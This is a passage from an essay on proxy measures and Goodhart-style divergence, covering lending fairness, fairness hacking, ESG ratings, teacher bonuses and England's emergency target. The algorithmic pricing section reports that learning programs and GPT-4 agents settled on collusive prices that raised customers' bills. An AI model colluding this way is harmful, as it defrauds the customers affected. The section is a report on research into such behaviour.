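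*Fairness Hacking* calls Northpointe's reply to its critics arguably the most famous case of picking a metric that makes an algorithm look fair. That seems too harsh. Northpointe had an interest in the answer, but the criterion it cited is serious, and no software could have met both that criterion and its critics' criterion without perfect prediction or equal rates of reoffending between groups. The example shows how optimising a score built from conflicting criteria can do harm, although optimisation did not cause this conflict. The paper is more convincing when it says that countermeasures against choosing metrics for their results are still at an early stage. Methods against p-hacking can correct for the number of tests someone runs, but they can't determine which kind of fairness matters most.

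### When equal lending rates harm borrowers

*Demographic parity* requires a decision-maker to accept the same share of each group. A bank, for example, would lend to the same share of Black and White applicants. The criterion is meant to help the group that banks have served badly, so *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens to borrowers' credit scores after loans made under it.

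They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and the share of people at each score who failed to pay their debts. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank's break-even point depends on how much it loses on a default relative to its profit on a repaid loan. The table gives the calculations for the borrower and the bank, with the bank's profit on a repaid loan set to 1.

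| Chance of repayment | Expected change in borrower's score | Bank's expected return if a default costs 4 | Bank's expected return if a default costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +64 | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| 90% | +53 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 67% | 0 | −0.67 | −2.67 |
| 50% | −38 | −1.50 | −4.50 |

If a default costs a bank four times what a repaid loan earns, a bank that only wants profit won't lend to applicants whose chance of repaying is below 80%. Applicants with a chance between 67% and 80% would benefit from a loan but don't get one, so lending more to the disadvantaged group at first raises its average score. Once the bank is lending to applicants below 67%, each further loan lowers the average. The average change in score therefore rises with the lending rate, peaks and then falls, eventually below zero. This is the same pattern as the publication count in a research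 department, with the lending rate as the proxy.

In the simulation with a cost of 4, a bank following demographic parity lent to so many Black applicants that their average score fell. With a cost of 10, the bank was already so cautious that parity did not lower the score. In both cases, the group's average score rose under a profit-seeking bank and under one following *equality of opportunity*, which requires lending at equal rates to the applicants in each group who would repay.

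Optimisation causes the gap here, because the bank meets the criterion by lending past the point where lending helps. But the evidence is a simulation. The credit scores and default rates are real, while the 75-point gains and 150-point losses are assumptions, and nobody followed actual borrowers. Liu and colleagues also offer an argument for parity, which does harm in fewer circumstances if banks underestimate how often the disadvantaged group repays. They suggest that anyone with a good model of how loans affect borrowers should drop the proxy and choose loans to raise the group's average score, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up.

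Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used the same credit data to ask whether a fairer lending policy can also turn out better for the bank. They found the best policy for each of 200 weights on fairness, simulated lending to 500,000 applicants, and evaluated each policy again on the applicants' new scores. In their main setting, a default costs the bank five times what it earns on a repaid loan.

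When fairness meant a low rejection rate for the worse-off group, giving it too little weight benefited neither the bank nor that group. With a 75-point gain for repayment, every weight below about 0.19 had a fairer alternative that left one of them better off and the other no worse off. Applicants just below the bank's break-even point who got a loan and repaid it became better customers. The cut-off rose with the gain from repaying, from 0.09 for a gain of 37.5 points to 0.27 for a gain of 150.

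The result changed when fairness meant equal rejection rates. The bank could close the gap partly by rejecting more White applicants. At a fairness weight of about 0.4, it had raised their minimum score from around 600 to 700. It lost so much business that it did best by giving fairness no weight.

These results contradict the 2018 paper less than they may seem to. Valdrighi and colleagues measured borrowers' interests mainly by rejection rates, whereas Liu and colleagues used credit scores. Valdrighi and colleagues also assumed that a rejection lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. Under that assumption, a loan is better than a rejection for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying. In the earlier model, the threshold was 67%. Liu and colleagues note that a refusal can lower a real score, but only slightly compared with a default, so the 50-point assumption may overstate the benefit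 of lending.

In another of the 2026 simulations, a measure improves because people are worse off. Borrowers' scores cannot rise, and a default lowers them by 150 points. Putting some weight on fairness leads the bank to lend to more Black applicants who will probably default. Once they default, their scores drop and the bank correctly rejects more of them. The bank's accuracy therefore improves even though Black applicants' average chance of repaying has fallen and the bank's profits on the same loans have not improved.

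### Choosing the model that passes the test

Under American discrimination law, a company whose selection method disadvantages a protected group may have to show that no less discriminatory method would meet its business needs, which gives companies a reason to search for fair models. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, tested how misleading such a search can be. They trained four kinds of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software designed to equalise approval rates for men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

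| Model | Average gap in approval rates | Gap on the division that most favoured logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, but anyone who saw only the most favourable division would have picked it as the fairest. The same thing happened with a German credit dataset, where its gap averaged 9.2% but was 0.8% at best. This is the regressional mechanism, in which selection makes a reasonable measure misleading.

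A second experiment trained the models in one part of Boston and applied them in another. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%, and the gaps for the other three models also grew. The original measurements did not hold outside the data they came from, so repeating the test on more splits of that data would not have revealed the problem. Black and colleagues recommend that companies register their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis they run, and check models on hypothetical populations as well as the one at hand. Ten attempts were enough to produce a reversal in each of the two datasets, though two datasets are too few to establish how common such reversals are.

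Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) defend the search itself in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They argue that many models can solve a prediction problem equally well, so when one disadvantages a group, there is almost always a less discriminatory model that performs as well. If so, a company that doesn't search is discriminating needlessly. In *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) agree that such models can nearly always be identified in hindsight on a fixed set of people, but find it harder to predict how they will perform on new people. The two positions are compatible, because a company can search as widely as it likes for a fair model if it then measures the chosen model's fairness on data that played no part in the choice.

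### Sellers that learn to cooperate

The trading agents that agreed to keep prices high showed how cooperation can hurt customers. Suppose two sellers can make a product for 2 per unit and customers buy 10 − *p* units at price *p*. If the sellers compete until the price reaches 2, they make no profit and customers gain 32. If they cooperate fully and charge 6, they make 16 between them and customers gain only 8. Moving from no cooperation to the maximum therefore costs customers 24, which is more than the 16 the sellers gain.

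Software can reach this kind of outcome by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program's objective was to maximise its own profit, using the previous round's prices as input. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices. With two sellers, they usually captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms, and with four they still captured more than half.

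The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut prices in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to their earlier level. This pattern distinguishes collusion from a failure to learn, because a program that had not discovered lower prices would not be expected to punish a rival for charging them.

The programs maximised profit, not a cooperation score. They would still have scored highly on cooperation, but such a score would have been a poor measure of welfare from the start because it left out the customers. Optimisation made this omission harmful by leading the programs to cooperate in a way that is profitable because it raises customers' bills.

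Language models have weakened sceptics' objection that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, during which a real market would have changed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents' prices were well above the competitive level. The researchers instructed the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Adding a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level.

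*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, also provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only when all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how stations priced, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is what we would expect if the software weakened competition.

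### Cooperation in morally framed games

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* counts cooperation as the moral choice. It put nine language models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, into two games with a partner. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, each player decides how much to pay into a fund that multiplies the payments and divides the total equally, so everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by contributing less. The models played both games in a plain version and in three business settings:

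- Two partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings honestly.
- Two rival AI companies decide whether to respect users' privacy.
- Two rival manufacturers decide whether to pay for a cleaner production process.

Cooperation rose for every model when the game had a moral setting.

| Model | Cooperation, plain game | Cooperation, moral settings | Payoff, plain game | Payoff, moral settings |
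|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 67.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 99.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100% | 91.5% |

The payoff columns measure almost the same thing as the cooperation rate, in reverse, so they are not an independent outcome. The payoff figure compares what a model earned in a round with the most and least it could have earned, given its partner's choice. In both games the selfish choice always earns the most and full cooperation the least, so the payoff is essentially 100% minus the cooperation rate. For all nine models, the two figures add up to within two points of 100%. The table therefore can't show that acting morally lowered payoffs by more than the rules of the games guarantee.

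The differences between settings are more informative. Most models cooperated most when selfishness would hurt a business partner, and least when it would violate users' privacy. The paper notes that the harm in the privacy and production settings falls on outsiders, and suggests that the models may have responded to whether the other player was a partner or a rival. If so, a high overall score could come largely from loyalty to partners, which price-fixing cartels also depend on.

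The paper also reports that models cooperated less when they risked elimination for earning too little, and less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the fund game. Part of the difference between the games comes from how the score treats partial contributions. GPT-4o's score in the fund game dropped markedly when only full contributions counted as moral.

Cooperation arguably should change with the setting, since a contract gives a player a moral reason to cooperate and the plain game doesn't. The effect is also more than an accident of wording, because paraphrasing the instructions changed the score by only 1.8 percentage points on average in the two models and two configurations tested. A cooperation rate from one setting is therefore poor evidence about another. Optimisation didn't cause this problem, since nobody had trained the models to raise the score. The score's meaning depends on the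 setting because the same act between two rivals can protect the public in one market and cheat it in another.

### Ratings of companies' ethics

Investors who want to avoid unethical companies often rely on *ESG ratings*, composite scores of a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same companies. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate above 0.9.

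They traced only 6% of the disagreement to differences in weights. Another 38% came from rating different things, as when one agency includes lobbying and another does not. The remaining 56% came from measuring the same thing differently, for example when one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.

The agencies don't agree on what they are measuring, so averaging their ratings doesn't recover a common concept. Averaging could largely correct for the disagreement if all six measured the same quality with independent errors of equal size. A correlation of 0.54 between ratings would then imply that each agency's ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with that quality, and that the average of the six had a correlation of about 0.94. The study compares agencies at one time and doesn't follow companies as they try to improve their ratings, so it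 is evidence of poor measurement but not of damage from optimisation.

One advantage of disagreement among the six ratings is that a company finds it harder to game them all, provided investors look at all six and don't simply quote the most flattering. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without combining them into one score, partly for this reason. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria instead, including integrity and the quality of work.

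Legal records provide a measure of company conduct that is separate from ESG ratings. In *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal (2022) compared American funds that described themselves as ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with ordinary funds from the same financial institution in the same year. The companies in the ESG funds had worse records of complying with labour and environmental laws. They were more likely to disclose their carbon emissions voluntarily, but they also emitted more per unit of revenue. ESG scores were correlated with how much companies disclosed, but not with their compliance records.

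Disclosure is a plausible measure of conduct, since companies with something to hide might keep quiet. But it also costs less than making factories cleaner, so it is an obvious way for companies to raise their scores. The study can't show whether companies disclosed more to please the agencies or whether disclosure was a poor measure of conduct all along.

Some rating agencies reply that critics have misunderstood the ratings, which are meant to measure how environmental and social problems threaten a company's profits rather than how the company affects the world. On that view, a polluter that manages its legal risks well can deserve a high rating. Fund managers can add that large companies attract more inspections, and that owning shares in an offender gives them a chance to change it. If the agencies are right, the ratings don't measure what many buyers thought they did. A fund that buys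 shares in offenders to reform them should be able to show that their records improve afterwards.

### The Doing Business index

From 2003, the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Local experts, such as lawyers, estimated the time and cost of procedures like getting a construction permit, and the Bank combined the results into a ranking. Governments competed to rank higher. India's prime minister had made this an explicit aim, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

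The Bank also asked thousands of companies how long such procedures had taken. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared the companies' answers with the official times for construction permits, operating licences and imports, and found that the official times were a poor guide to what companies had experienced. Where governments enforce rules weakly, a company's wait depends on the arrangement it can make with officials, and some companies get through far faster than the law would suggest.

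Much of this gap exists because the index measured the law on paper. Optimisation could widen it, because a government can shorten a legal procedure without making its offices faster. But a comparison of countries at one time doesn't show how much of the gap arose that way. Defenders of the index replied that it had always openly been a measure of rules, and that it had led many governments to abolish pointless ones.

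The Bank ended the report in September 2021 because of a different problem. It had suspended the report in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that staff had changed China's figures for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership, which raised the country from 85th to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied wrongdoing.

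The altered figures were false reports, not a case of a metric diverging from its goal. But the ranking mattered to governments, which helps explain the pressure to alter them, much as Campbell's law predicts. The gap between law and practice is a separate problem. The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first published in 2024, addresses it by combining experts' accounts of the rules with surveys of what companies experience.

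## Evidence from economics: paying people by a measure

An experiment can show the effect of paying people by a measure, unlike a comparison of countries at one time. If researchers pay a randomly chosen group by a measure and leave everyone else's pay alone, later differences between the groups are effects of the payment. Economists have run such experiments on teachers, and have also estimated how a hospital target affected deaths. In some of these cases only the measure improved, and in others the goal improved too.

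### Paying for one task can hurt another

In the United States, people have long argued about whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that the standard economic model fitted only the supporters' view, because in that model a worker has a single task and pay can change only how hard they try. When a worker has several tasks, pay also affects how they divide their attention between them.

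Suppose tests measure basic skills well but do not measure creative thinking. If the two compete for a teacher's time, a bonus for test scores discourages creative work, because the teacher could spend that time earning the bonus instead. The school cannot offer a matching bonus for creative thinking, so it can protect creative work only by cutting the bonus for basic skills. But if the tasks help each other, perhaps because one well-planned lesson serves both, the school should pay more for basic skills than it otherwise would.

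In one case, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's care and courtesy. The builder has to divide time between the two, and a job done without any care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to spend all that time on speed, whereas a builder on a fixed fee has no reason to favour either and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus.

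Pay in fast-food chains fits this theory. Franchisees, who run their own restaurants, paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profits. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, but a manager with a large sales bonus could neglect it and leave the company with the loss. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a salaried job.

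### What an incomplete measure costs

The economist George Baker worked out how much value an employer loses by paying for the wrong mix of tasks. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a simple version with two tasks. An employee puts effort *a*₁ into the first and *a*₂ into the second. Apart from luck, the work is worth *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ to the employer, or **f**·**a** for short, and the measure records **g**·**a**. The employee receives a salary plus *b* for each unit of the measure, and effort costs the employee (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2.

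The employee adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost more than it earns, which gives **a** = *b***g**. Substituting this into the value of the work and subtracting the cost of effort gives the surplus that employer and employee share:

*b*(**f**·**g**) − ½*b*²|**g**|².

The surplus is highest when *b* = (**f**·**g**)/|**g**|², where it equals ½|**f**|²cos²θ, with θ the angle between **f** and **g**. Paying directly for the value of the work would produce ½|**f**|², so cos²θ is the largest share of the possible surplus that paying by the measure can produce. The angle is small when the measure rewards tasks roughly in proportion to how much they matter.

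The table applies the formula to a job in which both tasks matter equally, so **f** = (1, 1) and the highest possible surplus is 1.

| What the measure counts | **g** | Best pay rate | Surplus at that rate | Surplus is negative above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks equally | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The second task at half weight | (1, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Only the first task | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
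| The second task as a negative | (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Paying staff by a measure that gives the second task half its proper weight still yields 90% of the possible surplus, while paying them by one that ignores that task yields 50%. The last row could describe a call centre that scores staff on calls per hour, so that taking time to solve a caller's problem lowers their score.

Tying too much pay to an incomplete measure can be worse than tying none to it. When the measure counts only the first task, a pay rate of 3 leads the employee to do work worth 3 at a cost of 4.5, a loss of 1.5. The loss comes entirely from excessive effort, and an employer who looked only at output would miss it, because output is higher than at any lower pay rate. The second task doesn't suffer, because in Gibbons's cost formula effort on one task does not make the other harder. For output to fall, effort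 on one task must make the other harder, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, or the measure must reward something harmful.

Baker also used the model to argue against choosing measures by their correlation with the goal. In Gibbons's words, "alignment is more important than noise". A division's accounting profits and its company's share price may move together because both follow the wider economy. But a division manager paid by this year's profits has a reason to neglect investments that would raise the share price later.

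When a firm that installed car windscreens switched from salaries to payment for each windscreen, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted and kept productive workers. This case is close to the one in the first row of the table. Gibbons regards it as an exception, because few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor. The retailer Sears paid mechanics in its car repair shops a commission on the repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

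### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, began offering prizes to teachers in rural western Kenya. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) followed 100 schools that the education ministry considered particularly in need of help. The charity offered prizes at 50 of them, chosen at random, for two years. Teachers of grades 4 to 8 won if their school had one of the best average scores, or one of the largest improvements, in the district's government exams. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. Of the 50 schools, 24 received prizes.

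The charity tried to prevent the most obvious abuse, pushing weak pupils out of school. Its formula included every pupil enrolled at the start. Anyone who missed a multiple-choice exam got 15 marks out of 100, fewer than the 25 a pupil would probably get by guessing. The charity also set its own exams, which had no effect on the prizes. In the second year these mostly asked pupils to write in their answers, while nearly all the government exams were multiple choice.

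The table shows how the prize schools differed from the other 50 in the second year, when teachers had seen how the scheme worked. Scores are in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.1 would move a median pupil to the 54th percentile.

| Outcome | Difference in prize schools | Clearly distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 | Yes |
| Pupils sitting the government exams | +7.0 percentage points | Yes |
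| Scores on the government exams | +0.14 | Borderline |
| Scores on the charity's exams | −0.02 | No |
| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 percentage points | No |
| Teacher attendance | +0.2 percentage points | No |
| Pupils given homework | −0.8 percentage points | No |
| Test preparation sessions held | +7.4 percentage points | Yes |

About two thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from more pupils sitting the exams. Since the dropout rate did not change, the additional exam-takers were already enrolled and would otherwise have skipped the exams, which cost about $2 to enter. The penalty for absence was meant to keep children in school, but it also let teachers raise the score without teaching pupils more.

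The rest of the gain came from higher marks, some of which probably reflect exam technique. In the charity's English exam, pupils in the prize schools did 3.6 percentage points better on the harder multiple-choice questions but only 2.2 points better on the written ones, and the second difference could be due to chance. This pattern would be expected if teachers had told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, but the comparison rests on only four multiple-choice questions.

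Teachers' reports made the scheme look better than their pupils' reports did. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed in the prize schools said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. Teachers in the region were absent about 20% of the time, and the prizes did not change that.

An earlier version of the study, *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2003), suggests another way to tell teaching from coaching. In its model, a pupil's score depends on everything they have learned so far and on "signaling effort", which raises only the current score. Gains should therefore outlast the prizes only if they came from teaching. In the year after the prizes ended, the difference on the formula fell to 0.03, and the difference in government exam marks fell to about 0.08, which could have been due to chance. But the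 estimates for that year are too imprecise to rule out that pupils kept all their gains, and the effects of most education programmes fade when the programmes end.

The trial is good evidence of divergence, because scores on the formula rose while broader outcomes barely changed. It isn't evidence of overoptimisation, since no broader outcome clearly got worse. The difference between the programme's effects on the two sets of exams is also uncertain. The results are compatible with a gain of up to about 0.11 on the charity's exams, and Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects do not differ significantly. The increase in exam attendance is firmer evidence that schools found a shortcut.

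Some pupils may have benefited from the coaching even if they learned little. Exam results determine who gets into secondary school, and children from richer families already had more help preparing. But secondary school places are limited, so a pupil who gets in through better exam technique may take a place from another pupil.

### Two tests in the United States

American researchers have compared tests that carry rewards or penalties with tests that don't. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein et al., 2000) compares results on the Texas state test, which the state used to judge schools, with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which the federal government gives to samples of pupils and from which schools have little to gain. Scores rose much more on the state test. The gap between White pupils and pupils of colour narrowed sharply on the state test, but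 on the national assessment it was larger and had widened slightly. Texas pupils did make more progress than the national average in fourth-grade mathematics on the national assessment, so some of their gains were real.

Brian Jacob (2005) found a similar difference in Chicago, using a low-stakes state test instead of the national assessment. From 1996, the city held back pupils with low scores and put weak schools on probation. Scores on the city's test rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on the state test. The gains were largest in skills that the city's test covered. Some schools also improved their results by placing more pupils in special education. Glewwe and colleagues cite Daniel Koretz's estimate that a reward programme in Kentucky raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, with much smaller effects on another test.

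These comparisons are less conclusive than a trial. Two tests can cover different material, so a real improvement in what schools teach may raise scores on only one. Schools may also change for other reasons when a state introduces a new test. But the difference appeared in several places, and the narrowing racial gap in Texas shows how misleading the high-stakes test could be about a goal many people cared about.

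Pressure to raise state test scores has also led to real gains on the low-stakes national assessment, at least in mathematics. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared states that already had school accountability systems with states that had to introduce them under the federal No Child Left Behind Act. They found that the law raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on the national assessment by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, but did not raise reading scores.

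### Bonuses for teachers in Andhra Pradesh

In 2005 Muralidharan and Sundararaman began a larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, reported in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011). They randomly divided 300 rural primary schools into three groups. In the first, each teacher earned a bonus based on the average improvement of their own pupils in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. In the second, every teacher in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The third group had no bonuses.

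Teachers received 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in their pupils' average score, except that the first five points earned nothing in the first year. The average bonus was meant to be about 3% of a year's salary. Every pupil's progress counted towards the average, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on pupils near a pass mark. A pupil who took the first test but missed the last one was counted as making no progress in the first year and as losing five points in the second. Outside teams gave the tests and marked them the same day.

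Pupils also took tests in science and social studies, for which no teacher earned a bonus. The first column of results covers both kinds of bonus. The second column comes from *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) and covers pupils who spent all five years of primary school with teachers on individual bonuses.

| Subject | Bonus? | Gain after two years | Gain after five years, individual bonuses |
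|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Telugu | Yes | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Science | No | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Science scores rose in the bonus schools, although they should have fallen if teachers had simply moved time from science to mathematics. Muralidharan and Sundararaman think the scores rose because pupils who read and calculate better also learn other subjects more easily. Once they accounted for each pupil's progress in mathematics and Telugu, attending a bonus school made almost no further difference to science or social studies scores.

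They also looked for coaching within the two subjects that earned bonuses. After two years, pupils in bonus schools did 4.3 percentage points better on questions that had appeared in earlier tests and 3.9 points better on new ones. These pupils also did better on written questions and on questions that presented familiar ideas in an unfamiliar form. In the second year, the gain in Telugu was larger on multiple-choice questions than on others, so exam technique may explain part of that gain.

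The teachers behaved surprisingly like those in Kenya. They were absent about as often as teachers without bonuses, and observers saw no difference in their classrooms. But 64% said they had done special preparation for the tests, compared with 32% in the other schools, and 16% had taught extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5%. More test preparation by itself is therefore poor evidence that pupils are learning less of everything else.

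Glewwe and colleagues objected that pupils could have used their exam technique in science and social studies too, since some of those questions were multiple choice. They suggested waiting to see whether the gains lasted after the bonuses ended. The five-year results can't show this, because the pupils' teachers could still earn bonuses. But exam technique alone seems unlikely to explain gains of 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies, especially as pupils in the five-year study also did better on written questions and on questions that tested understanding.

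The two kinds of bonus had similar effects in the first year, but after two years the average gain in mathematics and Telugu was 0.28 standard deviations with individual bonuses and 0.15 with group ones. Pupils who spent five years under group bonuses did not do significantly better than pupils in schools without bonuses. The Kenyan prizes were also for whole schools, so the trials differ less than their headline results suggest.

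### England's four-hour emergency target

The four-hour target for English emergency departments led to cancelled operations and ambulance queues, but it may also have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) linked death records to 24.7 million emergency department visits made between April 2011 and March 2013.

By then, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient. Managers of hospitals that kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Computer systems warned doctors when a patient was close to the four-hour limit, and many departments employed someone to track waiting times.

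The four-hour target applied to every public hospital, so Gruber and colleagues had no comparison group and used the pattern of waiting times instead. Far more patients than expected left just before four hours, and fewer than expected left afterwards. To estimate what waiting times would have been without the target, they fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who waited less than three hours or more than about six hours and forty minutes, then used it to fill in the numbers between.

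To estimate the target's effect on deaths, Gruber and colleagues had to account for a change in the mix of patients. Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, so moving them into the group that leaves before four hours would raise that group's death rate even if nobody's care had changed. The researchers calculated the death rate expected from this change alone and attributed any remaining difference to the target. The method assumes that the patients hospitals hurried were typical of those who would otherwise have waited more than four hours. The patients' ages and other recorded characteristics were consistent with this.

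The target shortened waits by 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it brought under the four-hour limit. It also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to order more tests and admit more patients. Many of the extra patients admitted received little further treatment, which suggests that they were admitted to end their measured wait. With more admissions, government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%.

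Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients (Gruber and colleagues, 2023), and deaths within a year fell by 3%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimated that there were about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. It found that each year of healthy life gained cost about as much as it does with other treatments the health service pays for.

Shorter waits probably explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Deaths fell more in groups of patients whose waits fell more, but not in groups whose admissions rose more. Gruber and colleagues caution on the economics website VoxEU that this comparison does not prove causation. They estimate that hospitals misrecorded fewer than 1% of waiting times, and altering records would not reduce deaths, so it cannot explain much of the result.

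The study is strong evidence that a target can distort decisions and still improve the outcome people care about, but it does not show that the policy was good for everyone. It assumes that the target had no effect on patients with much shorter or much longer waits, and it measures waits from when a patient enters the department. It would not count a death against the target if the patient died after waiting outside in an ambulance, or because the hospital cancelled their operation. It also estimates only the effect of the deadline once hospitals had introduced new staff and computer systems to meet the target, and leaves out the effect of those changes.

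### Why some measures did more good than others

The effect of a bonus depends partly on how easily people can raise the measure without doing other useful work, and on how much the work that raises the measure contributes to the goal. Muralidharan and Sundararaman discuss both factors in a model of teachers who can either teach well or coach pupils for a test.

Suppose an hour of good teaching produces one unit of learning. A hard-working teacher teaches for 30 hours a week. When the school introduces a bonus, the teacher moves 10 of those hours to coaching and adds 2 more hours of coaching. A less hard-working colleague, who teaches for 10 hours a week, moves 3 of them to coaching and adds 8 more.

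| Teacher | Learning before the bonus | Learning after, if coaching is half as useful as teaching | Learning after, if coaching is 90% as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | 30 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| Less hard-working | 10 | 12.5 | 16.9 |

The bonus raises learning if the usefulness of an hour of coaching, relative to an hour of teaching, is greater than the share of coaching hours taken from teaching. The first teacher took 10 of 12 coaching hours from teaching, and the second took 3 of 11. Bonuses are therefore safest where people were doing little before, or where working for the measure is nearly the same as working for the goal.

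Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that both conditions were likely in India, where a national survey had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and ordinary teaching already concentrated on exams. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the Kenyan prizes worked less well. Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often, and according to the 2003 version of that study, most teaching in many developing countries is by rote. The difference probably has more to do with how the schemes worked. In Kenya many pupils didn't normally sit the exams, so persuading them to attend was an easy way to raise the score. In India about 93% of pupils took the tests at the end of the first year, so there was much less to gain from raising attendance. An Indian teacher could also earn more for each extra point of improvement, whereas a Kenyan teacher received nothing unless the whole school won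 a prize.

The sizes of the rewards explain less, because they were similar. The Kenyan prizes were worth roughly 2% to 4% of a year's salary, and the average Indian bonus about 3%. Larger rewards don't guarantee a response either. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay did not improve pupils' results. If a bonus doesn't change the measure, the trial cannot show whether the measure would diverge from the goal if people tried harder to raise it.

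Hospitals took shortcuts to meet the emergency target, but it still worked because waiting is itself dangerous for some patients. Even a hospital that cared only about the target had to do something useful to meet it. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than five million patients in England that linked long waits before admission to a higher risk of death. The study found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. It was observational, so some patients may have waited longer because their cases were more complicated. Stephen Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used this sort of evidence to oppose a plan to abolish the target, which critics had called arbitrary and unrelated to patients' health.

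A measure can be useful for setting pay even if it leaves out nearly everything about the goal. Teacher attendance doesn't measure what happens in a lesson, but teachers have to be present to teach a class. Glewwe and colleagues report that paying teachers for attendance worked well in a programme run by an Indian charity, where outside monitors checked it.

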